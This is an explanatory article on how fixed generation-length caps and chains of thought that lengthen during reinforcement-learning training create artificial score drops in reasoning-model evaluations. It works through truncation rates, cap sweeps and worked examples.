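# Generation-length caps and growing chains of thought as a cause of apparent cliffs in reasoning-model evaluation

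## Why reasoning outputs grow and what happens when they reach the token limit

Evaluations of language models normally limit the length of each reply. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that limit can determine most of its score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model twice on the same 1,319 school mathematics questions, with the same prompts and scoring rule. The model scored 0.08% in the first run, which limited each reply to eight tokens (units of text, often parts of words), and 93.18% in the second, which raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

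A token limit can lower scores even when it looks generous. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model averaged 62.4% with a budget of about 8,000 tokens but 31.94% with a budget of 2,048, and 93.3% of its outputs reached the smaller limit.

The problem gets worse when someone evaluates a model repeatedly during training. Models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning often write longer outputs as training goes on, while the evaluation's token limit stays fixed. When many outputs start to exceed the limit, the score can fall steeply even though the model could still solve the questions with a higher limit.

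### The two ways an output ends

A reasoning model writes one token at a time, starting with a chain of thought and ending with the final answer. The prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), specifies one marked field for the reasoning and a second field after it for the answer. Both fields share one token limit, so long reasoning can leave too few tokens for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is named after this shared limit.

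Reasoning can use up much of the token limit. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4 wrote an average of about 379 tokens per question, while its reasoning version wrote about 6,066. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reasoning version's score dropped from 72.23% to 53.48%.

Generation stops when the model writes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the reply as complete, or when the output reaches the generation cap, a limit on the number of new tokens. The evaluator sets the cap, using max_new_tokens in Hugging Face's software or max_tokens in vLLM, and the engine, the program that runs the model, enforces it. An output's natural length is the number of tokens it would have without a cap. An output that ends at the cap is a truncated output, and the share of such outputs is the truncation rate. The prompt usually doesn't mention the cap, so the model writes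 as it would without one until the engine stops it.

In an invented example, a model has a cap of 512 tokens to solve a word problem whose answer is 72. The model restates the problem, works out an intermediate figure of 48 and starts to check it. At token 512 the engine stops mid-sentence, before the model has closed the reasoning field or opened the answer field. The saved text then goes to an extractor, a small program that looks for the final answer in an expected place, such as a box or the answer field. It finds no answer there, so the scorer records a zero, the same score it would give a model that finished its reasoning and answered 71. The average score does not distinguish these two failures, so the evaluator needs a record of why each output stopped to tell them apart.

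Some truncated outputs still earn credit because some extractors fall back on the last number in the text. That number is sometimes right, though in the example it would be 48, which is wrong. Nie and colleagues used a fallback of this kind with Qwen3-8B. At a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of outputs finished on their own, and 99.0% of those were correct (the finished accuracy). Of the truncated outputs, 31.8% still earned credit. The 99.0% is not a good estimate of the score the model would reach with unlimited tokens, because the outputs that finish early probably belong to the easier questions.

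### Why training tends to lengthen outputs

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The trainer samples several outputs per question, grades each one, and adjusts the model to make the better outputs more likely. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per question and used a method called GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean grade from each output's grade and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct output then gets an "advantage" of +1.73, which raises its probability, and each wrong one gets −0.58, which lowers it.

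This grade does not take length into account. The obvious explanation for the growth is that longer reasoning solves more problems. Outputs in which the model checks its work or abandons a bad approach for another are right more often, so training reinforces those habits, which use more tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits this account: its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its outputs steadily lengthened.

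The accuracy gained from longer reasoning can't fully explain why outputs grow, because they sometimes grow past the point where extra length helps. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained the same models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of their settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. For one model, the best version trained with a penalty scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per output, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

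Another explanation looks at the arithmetic of the training loss. In its original form GRPO divides each output's contribution by the number of tokens in it, so that every token in output *i* carries a weight proportional to

advantage of output *i* ÷ length of output *i*.

If a wrong output has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.00058 when the output has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 when it has 10,000. Each token in a long wrong output is therefore penalized less than each token in a short one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that this makes wrong outputs longer, and that observers mistake the extra length for a sign that the model is learning to reason.

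Among correct outputs, the same division instead favours short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), crediting Liu and colleagues, notes that training on correct outputs alone would tend to shorten them. The net effect on length therefore depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole outputs, correct outputs dominate the updates and the model's outputs tend to shrink.

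Two observations suggest that the formula does not cause all of the growth, though its share is unsettled. Nohara and colleagues found that wrong outputs ran much longer than correct ones when they trained a small base model with the per-output division. But they also saw length rise throughout training with a recipe based on DAPO, a variant that weights every token equally by dividing by the token count of the whole group. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions that the model already solved every time at the start of training. When all the grades in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so neither explanation applies directly to that question. Outputs still grew on these questions, most likely because habits learned on other questions spread to them. Growth was larger on the hard questions.

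Outputs often grow longer during training, but in some runs they shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), output length under plain GRPO fell almost to zero as the model learned to give only the answer, while a different reward without a length penalty made length increase sharply. Two GRPO models in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) averaged only 652 and 831 tokens per answer after training with a budget of 10,240 tokens. Batch size can also matter. Using the same base model, Nohara and colleagues saw length and validation scores fall together under one batch configuration and length rise under another. A falling score alone is therefore not evidence that outputs have exceeded the token limit.

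### The training cap and the evaluation cap

Trainers also need a cap, separate from the evaluation cap, because sampling long outputs takes a lot of compute. An output that reaches the training cap before its answer generally earns no credit for correctness, so training makes such outputs less likely. The training cap can therefore change the model, while the evaluation cap affects only how much of each output is scored. *PAEC* (2026) describes an experiment with a training cap of 3,072 tokens, which initially truncated about a tenth of outputs, and acknowledges that such a limit may select against long reasoning.

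If the evaluation cap is lower than the training cap, the evaluation may truncate the kind of long outputs that earned the model its reward in training. This mismatch can also arise partway through a run. Guo and colleagues doubled the training cap for DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and report that output length and performance both jumped at that step. Anyone still testing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) under the old limit could have missed part of the gain, or even recorded a loss.

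An evaluation cap above the training cap is safer, but it lets outputs run to lengths that training never rewarded. Nohara and colleagues trained with a cap of about 16,000 tokens and tested with a context of 32,000. Truncation might have caused the lower accuracy of their longest-writing models, so they retested the versions of one base model with a context of 64,000. The truncation rates barely changed, which means most outputs that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. The decline in accuracy also remained, so the cap did not explain it in these models.

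A cap that is large enough for one set of questions may be too small for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports results for eight models with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Their truncation rates were below 1% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, but reached about 11% on the harder AIME questions, with the four reasoning models having the highest rates. A cap can also become too small as newer models produce longer outputs. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the average output of reasoning models grows roughly fivefold a year, against 2.2-fold for other models. The estimate compares successive models, not checkpoints of one run, but it implies that a default cap chosen two years ago may be far too small now.

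### Apparent cliffs, and an older argument about metrics

An apparent cliff is a sharp change in a measured rate caused by the measurement method rather than by an equally sharp change in the model. The rate may be accuracy or a behaviour rate, which is the share of outputs in which a grader finds some behaviour such as refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same phrase for a test with a pass mark, where an underlying score can rise gradually while the share of passes jumps because many cases cross the mark at about the same time.

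The best-known argument of this kind concerns model size rather than caps. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly showed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the metric requires all *L* tokens of the answer to be right, accuracy is roughly *p* to the power *L*. For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in proportion to the error rate. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

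Later work has accepted part of this. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scored training checkpoints with continuous metrics, including the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and still found jumps. Zhao and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seed. The results fell into a successful cluster and a failing one, so a curve drawn from single runs can look smooth or abrupt depending on the seeds. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also question the gentler metric, because if the correct answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 is only one token away but off by 7,000. But their survey also reports an analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of public models that found no sharp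 transition on any of twelve benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not others, which seems right.

A generation cap produces sharp changes in measured accuracy by removing text before scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues described a different cause, limiting their claim to cases "when analyzing fixed model outputs", where the text stays the same and only the scoring changes. Verma's book contains an example of this scoring effect. He scored one set of outputs with three different extractors, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. An evaluator who suspects the metric can rescore the saved outputs. Rescoring usually fails when the cap is the cause, because a missing answer earns nothing even under a metric that gives partial credit, so the evaluator has to run the model again with a higher cap.

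## How steady growth in length becomes a sudden fall in a score

A generation cap can turn slow growth in length into a steep fall in the score, because length affects the score only when an output exceeds the cap. When typical outputs are far shorter than the cap, doubling their length barely changes the score. Once they are about half as long as the cap, another doubling or two pushes most of them over it.

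### Splitting the score by how outputs end

Let F(b) be the share of outputs whose natural length is at most the cap b. Let a_c be the finished accuracy and a_t the accuracy among truncated outputs. The score S is then

S = a_c F(b) + a_t (1 − F(b)).

Nie and colleagues derive this decomposition from the law of total probability and present it as a diagnostic, not as new algebra. If 60% of outputs finish, 90% of those are correct, and 10% of the truncated ones earn credit through a fallback extractor, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

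The formula always holds at the cap where a_c and a_t were measured, because it only recounts the correct outputs. It becomes a prediction when the same two accuracies are applied to another cap or checkpoint. Nie and colleagues tried this on MATH-500, and their prediction was off by about 12 points when they doubled the cap. The error arose because a_t had also roughly doubled, since longer fragments contain a usable answer more often.

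When truncated outputs receive no credit, a_t is zero and the score is a_c times F(b). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses this product to compare models, and takes logarithms to split the ratio of two scores into one term for completion and one for accuracy on finished outputs.

### Adding training time

Suppose that the logarithm of natural length follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s (the spread), and that median length grows at a constant rate g per training step. If the median starts at m₀, it is m₀ × e^(gt) after t steps. The share of outputs that finish is

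F(b, t) = Φ( (ln b − ln m₀ − g t) / s ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The quantity in the outer brackets falls by the same amount, g/s, at every step. Φ turns this straight line into an S-shaped curve, which stays near 1, drops, and then flattens near 0. It passes 50% at the step where the median equals the cap.

F is 90% when the bracket equals +1.28 and 10% when it equals −1.28. The bracket falls by g/s per step, so F takes about 2.56 s/g steps to drop from 90% to 10%. The drop is shorter when the distribution is narrower (smaller s) or growth is faster (larger g).

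A constructed example shows the size of the effect. A model's median output length starts at 4,000 tokens and doubles every 1,000 steps, while the evaluation cap is 32,768 tokens. The spread of lengths is 0.4, accuracy on finished outputs stays at 0.8, and truncated outputs score zero. The last column repeats the calculation with the cap doubled.

| Training step | Median natural length | Finished under 32,768 | Score, cap 32,768 | Score, cap 65,536 |
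|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 16,000 | 96% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 32,000 | 52% | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 64,000 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 128,000 | under 1% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The score falls almost to zero between steps 2,000 and 4,000, although length grew at the same percentage rate from the start and the model would have answered 80% of the questions correctly at every checkpoint if allowed to finish. The larger cap moves the whole curve 1,000 steps later, because the median length doubles every 1,000 steps.

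With these values, the share of responses that finish falls from 90% to 10% over about 1,480 steps, or 740 if length doubled every 500 steps. The same curve can look gradual or sudden depending on how far apart the checkpoints are. An evaluator who tests every 2,000 steps records scores of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.04, which looks like a collapse between the last two checkpoints. Testing every 250 steps would show no drop larger than about 0.14 between consecutive checkpoints.

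### How realistic the curve is

The growth rate in the example is plausible for part of a training run. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model's average output grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps after its developers raised the training cap from 8,000 to 16,000. At that pace, length would double roughly every 700 steps. But the model's output length then levelled off, and if a run's outputs stop growing well below the evaluation cap, the run never reaches the steep part of the curve.

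The spread of 0.4 is harder to defend, because it implies that an output at the 90th percentile is only 1.67 times as long as the median. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of 1,000 chat prompts and found that this ratio averaged 4.62, which corresponds to a spread of about 1.2. At that spread, the drop in the example would take about 4,400 steps, and few people would call it a cliff. The spread across a benchmark would probably be wider still, since lengths also differ from question to question. However, these were chat replies, and the lengths of reasoning outputs could vary more or less than these did.

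The bell shape is also doubtful. In the same data, the log-normal distribution assumed above passed a standard test of fit for 60.3% of prompts, while a related distribution with heavier tails passed for 93.1%. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* describes the lengths of standard models' outputs as roughly log-normal but those of reasoning models as having two peaks, at the token limits. The limits themselves may partly cause this pattern, because every output they cut off is recorded at the length of the cap.

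*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) gives better evidence for two groups. It reran 50 MATH-500 problems on a distilled reasoning model (one trained on a larger model's outputs) with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The model finished 22 problems in under 750 tokens and ran past 4,000 on 11. Nie and colleagues' figures for Qwen3.5-9B look similar, with half of the outputs finished within 993 tokens but only 56.3% within 2,048. If lengths like these grew during training, the score would fall as the long group crossed the cap, hold steady, and fall again when the short group reached it. If some of the long outputs are loops that would never reach an answer, F stays below 1 however high the evaluator sets the cap.

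### Why a shorter cap can imitate longer outputs

Halving the cap has the same effect on the share of finished outputs as doubling every length, because an output of L tokens fits under half the cap exactly when an output of 2L tokens fits under the full cap. In the example, testing the step-0 model with caps of 32,768, 16,384, 8,192, 4,096 and 2,048 tokens would give scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.77, 0.42 and 0.04, the same as the first five checkpoints. A cap sweep, which repeats an evaluation of one model at several caps with everything else fixed, can therefore stand in for a training run.

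The sweep imitates training exactly only if training multiplies every natural length by the same factor, so that the distribution shifts along a logarithmic scale without changing shape. Training must also not change whether each complete output is right, or how often a fragment earns credit at a given fraction of its full length. Real training probably breaks the first condition. *Anti-Length Shift* found more growth on hard questions, which would widen the distribution and make the real fall more gradual than the sweep suggests. The second condition conflicts with the purpose of training, which is to change which outputs are right. The sweep therefore shows only what growth in length would do on its own.

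Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio of cap to length in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their "relative budget" is the token budget divided by the average number of tokens a model needs to reach its first correct solution. They assume that the standard deviation of that number grows in proportion to its average, which is close to assuming a constant s. They trained separate copies of small models with different caps. Accuracy was negligible when the ratio was far below 1, climbed steeply as it approached 1, and rose little beyond about 1.5.

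The steep part is about where the calculation above would place it, but the experiment is not a clean test of the equivalence. Its caps applied during training, so each copy also learned something different. The number of tokens needed to reach a solution is also not the same as the natural length, because a model may keep checking after it has the answer. In Wachi and colleagues' theory, the ratio moves the other way during training because the reward is higher for early solutions, so the model learns to reach them sooner and the same cap becomes more generous.

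Comparisons also need to match the cap relative to each model's natural output length, rather than just the average number of tokens produced. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* compares its model, truncated at 2,048 tokens, with two versions of the same model trained to write about that much. The trained versions scored 61.0% and 62.3%, nearly twice the truncated model's score. All three produced about 2,000 tokens per output, but the trained versions had mostly finished by then and the original had not. When most outputs have hit the cap, an evaluator can't work out the ratio of cap to natural length from the average number of tokens recorded.

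### Easy questions finish first

The example kept accuracy on finished outputs at 0.8. On a real benchmark, this accuracy would drift, because the outputs that finish under a tight cap are not a random sample.

The clearest account of this uses methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, collected ten outputs per question from each of ten model set-ups on 2,787 competition problems, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. At any budget an output is in one of three states: finished and correct, finished and wrong, or still running. For a truncated output the evaluator knows only that its natural length exceeds the cap, and not whether it would have ended right. Finished accuracy at a budget b is

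P(correct by b) ÷ [P(correct by b) + P(wrong by b)],

and the outputs that count in the denominator change whenever b does.

In all ten set-ups, the rate at which running outputs finished correctly rose early and then declined. In several, including those with the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, the rate of wrong finishes eventually exceeded the rate of correct ones, so outputs that finished late were more often wrong than right. Wrong finishes stayed rare at every length for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and one Gemma model. A constant a_c is therefore a fair approximation for some models but a poor one for others.

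Longer complete outputs are also less accurate in other measurements, though the size of the effect varies somewhat. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern across six mathematics benchmarks, even among outputs well short of the limit. The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked examples. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) sorted the outputs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by length and found that accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. The fall was only 2.4 points among outputs that ended on their own, so most of the apparent effect of length in that model came from the cap.

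*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) varied output length on the same question by changing the prompt, and found that the model tended to succeed once its output passed a threshold specific to that question. Across different questions, the long outputs come from the hard ones, so lower accuracy among long outputs does not show that extra reasoning makes answers worse.

The same selection affects outputs that are still running. Suppose four outputs are in progress and three of them would be right if forced to answer now. If two of the right ones finish, accuracy among those still running drops from 75% to 50%, though no answer changed. Zhou and colleagues show that the change in accuracy among running outputs between two budgets exactly equals the change in accuracy among the outputs that run to the later budget, plus the change caused by the others finishing.

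To measure the two parts, they forced an answer every 512 tokens on a side branch while the original output continued. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's still-running outputs fell by 8.3 points. The outputs that kept going improved accuracy by 8.5 points, but the loss of those that finished lowered it by 16.8. The directions of these changes were the same in all eleven settings they tried, across six models. Cutting off these models' outputs at 2,048 tokens therefore discards reasoning that was still improving.

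Differences between questions also make the cliff less steep. Suppose half the questions in the constructed example are easy, with a starting median of 2,000 tokens and an accuracy of 0.95, and half are hard, with a starting median of 8,000 tokens and an accuracy of 0.65. Overall ability is still 0.80, the cap is 32,768 tokens, and everything else is unchanged.

| Training step | Finished | Finished accuracy | Score |
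|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 76% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3,000 | 51% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 4,000 | 26% | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The score now falls over about 4,000 steps, because responses to the hard questions cross the cap 2,000 steps before responses to the easy ones. The fall would be even more gradual on a benchmark with many levels of difficulty. Nie and colleagues' results suggest how far apart the levels can be: at a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 81.4% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 21.6% on the hardest. The cap alone is therefore a weaker explanation for an abrupt fall on a varied benchmark than for one on a narrow set of similar questions.

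Finished accuracy in the table rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while the model's ability stays the same. An evaluator who reported only this figure would show an improvement while the score fell almost to zero. Splitting the score with logarithms, as *Beyond Accuracy* does, doesn't remove the problem. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the score falls by 27%, which splits into a 34% fall in completion and an 11% rise in finished accuracy that is due entirely to selection.

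Excluding truncated outputs has the same weakness, though the bias should be smaller when the questions are alike. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested GPT-5 on adding binary numbers of different sizes and counted truncated outputs as wrong. Truncation was most common at intermediate sizes, so in three of four input formats accuracy both fell and rose as the numbers got longer. Excluding the truncated outputs would have raised accuracy at those sizes by up to 0.58 on the study's normalized scale. Sums of equal size probably differ little in difficulty, so the cap likely accounts for most of that difference, but the sums GPT-5 finished may still have been the easier ones.

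### When ability changes too

A model's ability usually changes while its outputs grow. In the AceReason-Nemotron run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% over the same 500 steps in which outputs lengthened. If accuracy without a cap rose steadily from 0.60 to 0.90 over the 4,000 steps of the first constructed example, the measured scores would be 0.60, 0.67, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.04. Because the score rises for 2,000 steps and then collapses, an evaluator might well conclude that training had gone on too long and damaged the model, even though accuracy without a cap would be highest at the last checkpoint.

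Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the weaker models mostly wrote shorter outputs and failed by giving wrong answers, while most of the stronger ones wrote longer outputs and failed by running out of tokens. A tighter cap would therefore lower the stronger group's scores more. Stronger models do not always write more, however. Gemma4-31B had the highest rate of correct completion, yet its outputs were short and few reached the cap.

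It is just as possible to mistake a real decline in reasoning for an effect of the cap. A model whose reasoning is getting worse may also write more, and then accuracy on finished outputs, a_c, and the share of outputs that finish, F(b), fall together. A fall in the score from 0.8 to 0.4 could come from half the outputs reaching the cap, from finished accuracy halving, or from some of each. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes a real decline when the model was first trained with an 8,000-token cap. The model had to learn to compress its reasoning, and its problem-solving dropped below the starting level before recovering over the next 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

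### Behaviour rates can rise as well as fall

Nothing in the decomposition is specific to accuracy. Let r_c be the share of finished outputs in which a grader finds some behaviour, and r_t the share of truncated outputs. The measured behaviour rate R is

R = r_c F(b) + r_t (1 − F(b)) = r_c + (r_t − r_c)(1 − F(b)).

As the truncation rate goes from 0 to 1, R moves from r_c, the rate at which the grader marks finished outputs positive, to r_t, the rate for truncated ones. R rises if r_t is higher than r_c, falls if it is lower, and stays the same if they are equal. Accuracy nearly always falls because a_t is nearly always below a_c. The measured rate of a behaviour can rise or fall.

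Suppose a grader finds self-correction in 60% of finished outputs and 90% of truncated ones, which are longer and so have more room for it. With the lengths of the first example, the measured rate stays near 60% up to step 2,000, then rises to 74% and 89% at the next two checkpoints. Suppose the grader also finds refusals in 10% of finished outputs but only 1% of truncated ones, because the model states a refusal only in its final answer. The measured refusal rate then falls from 10% to 6% to 1% over the same checkpoints. Someone watching both rates could report that the model had become more self-critical and more compliant, when only the length of its outputs had changed.

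The same selection problem applies here because truncated outputs come disproportionately from hard questions. A model may correct itself more often on those questions anyway, so part of the gap between r_t and r_c could be due to their difficulty rather than the missing text.

In some cases the rule shows that truncation matters little. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces where reasoning models get the habit of writing "wait" before they reconsider. About half of one fine-tuned model's outputs reached a 3,072-token limit, so the paper raised the limit to 8,192 for a control experiment. Because 23.3% of outputs still reached the limit, the paper chose, before any reinforcement learning began, to use the rate of "wait" among finished outputs as its main measure. After 400 steps that rate had dropped to 0.0003 of its starting value, and the rate over all outputs had dropped by the same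 factor. Truncation had only gone from 23.3% to 18.6%, a change too small to have produced that drop. If truncation had produced it, the two rates would also have differed.

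## Experiments that change only the cap

A cap sweep, which changes only the cap between runs, is the most direct way to measure what a generation cap does. The result is easiest to interpret under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The first 256 tokens of an output are then the same under a cap of 256 as under a cap of 1,024, so any difference in score comes from the text that the smaller cap removed. In practice, the outputs sometimes differ earlier, because small rounding differences between runs can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

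### One model at seven caps

Verma ran this experiment with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems. The model can write a long chain of thought before its answer ("thinking" mode) or give a short worked solution directly. The sweep below apparently used the direct mode.

| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
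|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the rise happens between caps of 128 and 512 tokens, a span of two doublings. A second sweep matched the first to within one question at the three caps they shared, and extended to 4,096 tokens with no further gain. Average output length was 290 tokens at a cap of 1,024 and 293 at 4,096, so the model hardly used the extra room.

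Verma also compared answers question by question. On a subset of 512 questions, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Random variation between runs would have produced changes in both directions. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 on the full set changed only seven final answers, and none became right.

These figures can be used to check the curve in the previous section, which assumed that the logarithm of output length is normally distributed. The shares that finished at 128, 256 and 512 tokens (0.9%, 40.8% and 97.0%) closely fit such a distribution with a median of about 276 tokens and a spread of about 0.33. Its mean would be 291 tokens, almost exactly what Verma measured. At this spread, lengths need to grow only 2.3-fold for the share of finished outputs to drop from 90% to 10%. The constructed example's spread of 0.4 is therefore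 realistic for short solutions to similar questions, though these figures provide little evidence about long chains of thought.

The truncation rate somewhat overstates how much the cap lowers accuracy. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of outputs finished but 51.55% were scored as correct, so at least 18% of the truncated outputs must have been scored as correct. Verma notes that some responses continue after stating their answer, and cutting off that extra text would not lower their scores.

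The book is self-published and has a single author, and its absolute scores call for some caution. At a cap of 512, accuracy was 92.04% in the sweep but at most 90.37% under the three rules in Verma's comparison of extractors. That difference is too small to cast doubt on the 87-point rise.

In a separate run with thinking switched on and a cap of 256 tokens, every output used all 256 on reasoning and stopped before giving an answer. Accuracy was 8.4%. Nie and colleagues report 18.0% for the same model, mode and cap, possibly because their extractor falls back on the last number in the output when it finds no answer.

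### Thinking and direct answers under the same cap

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in direct and thinking modes, with the same cap on total tokens for both. With a cap of 256 tokens, direct mode scored 87.5% and thinking mode 18.0%. With 512 tokens, the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. The rise within each mode is purely an effect of the cap, but the gap between modes is not, because switching modes changes more than the cap.

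With the same model and questions, their direct mode scored far higher at 256 tokens than Verma's 51.55%. Its outputs averaged about 150 tokens, while Verma's averaged 290, probably because the prompts differed. A cap that is nearly sufficient under one prompt can therefore cut off most outputs under another.

Finished and truncated outputs together account for the 56.9%, using the shares and accuracies given earlier for this cap:

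0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

About 20 of the 57 points came from truncated text, so they depend on how leniently the extractor treats fragments. Nie and colleagues say the score would fall below 6% without this leniency, and they attribute the drop to truncation. Truncation alone can't explain a score that low, because 37.4% of outputs finished. Only 6.1% of outputs contained an explicit final-answer marker, and 93.8% of those were correct, which gives 5.7%. The sub-6% figure therefore seems to mostly measure how often the model used the expected format.

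Thinking mode was also at a disadvantage on other tasks. The table shows results for MATH-500 and for five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult reasoning benchmark. Those five tasks had 1,187 questions in total, on subjects such as dates, logic and tracking objects.

| Cap (tokens) | MATH-500, direct | MATH-500, thinking | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
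| 256 | 16.6% | 4.2% | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| 512 | 40.6% | 6.2% | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| 1,024 | 59.8% | 18.0% | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% | not tested | not tested |

The hardware used for the MATH-500 runs changed between the 1,024-token and 2,048-token caps. Thinking mode scored 54.8% at 2,048 tokens on the later hardware, compared with 44.0% in a run on the earlier hardware that also used a different random seed. On GSM8K, a second run of thinking mode at 512 tokens scored 65.2%, compared with 56.9% in the first. Differences of a few points between single runs in this study are therefore weak evidence, including the 2.4-point lead for thinking mode on MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens. The gaps of 30 points or more at small caps are much too large to be explained by this variation between runs.

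### The crossover cap

Nie and colleagues call the cap at which thinking catches up with direct answering the crossover. If A is the accuracy of the direct mode, setting the decomposed score equal to A gives the share of thinking outputs that must finish:

F(b) = (A − a_t) / (a_c − a_t).

With the GSM8K figures at 512 tokens (93.1% for A, 99.0% for a_c and 31.8% for a_t), the formula gives about 91% as the share of thinking outputs that must finish for thinking mode to match direct mode. If every truncated output were wrong, the requirement would be 94%. At a cap of 2,048 tokens, about 93% finished and thinking mode scored 93.1%, so the crossover is close to the calculated value. Thinking mode used an average of 744 tokens to reach that score, against 153 for direct mode.

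The rise towards the crossover was more gradual than in Verma's sweep. The share of thinking outputs that finished rose from 37.4% at 512 tokens to about 93% at 2,048, which implies a spread of about 0.8 over that range. At that spread, lengths would have to grow more than sevenfold for the share of finished outputs to fall from 90% to 10%. Growing chains of thought could still lower a score substantially, but more gradually than the direct-mode data suggest.

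Nie and colleagues tested whether the formula can predict scores by drawing 20 random pilot samples of 50 GSM8K questions each. Predictions from these pilots differed from the measured accuracy by an average of 3.48 points across caps. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracies measured at 512 tokens predicted the score at 1,024 tokens to within 4.3 points and the score at 2,048 to within 0.8. These errors are much smaller than the 12-point error on MATH-500 described in the previous section.

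Nie and colleagues argue that the crossover estimate holds despite such errors because its simplified form doesn't use the accuracy of truncated outputs. This is plausible but only loosely tested, because their caps double at each step and so locate a crossover only to within a factor of two.

### Do larger models lose more?

With a 512-token cap on GSM8K, thinking mode scored below direct mode by 36.2 points for the 8B model, 77.7 for a 9B model and 77.1 for a 27B model. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's thinking outputs finished within the cap. Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more accuracy because they write longer chains.

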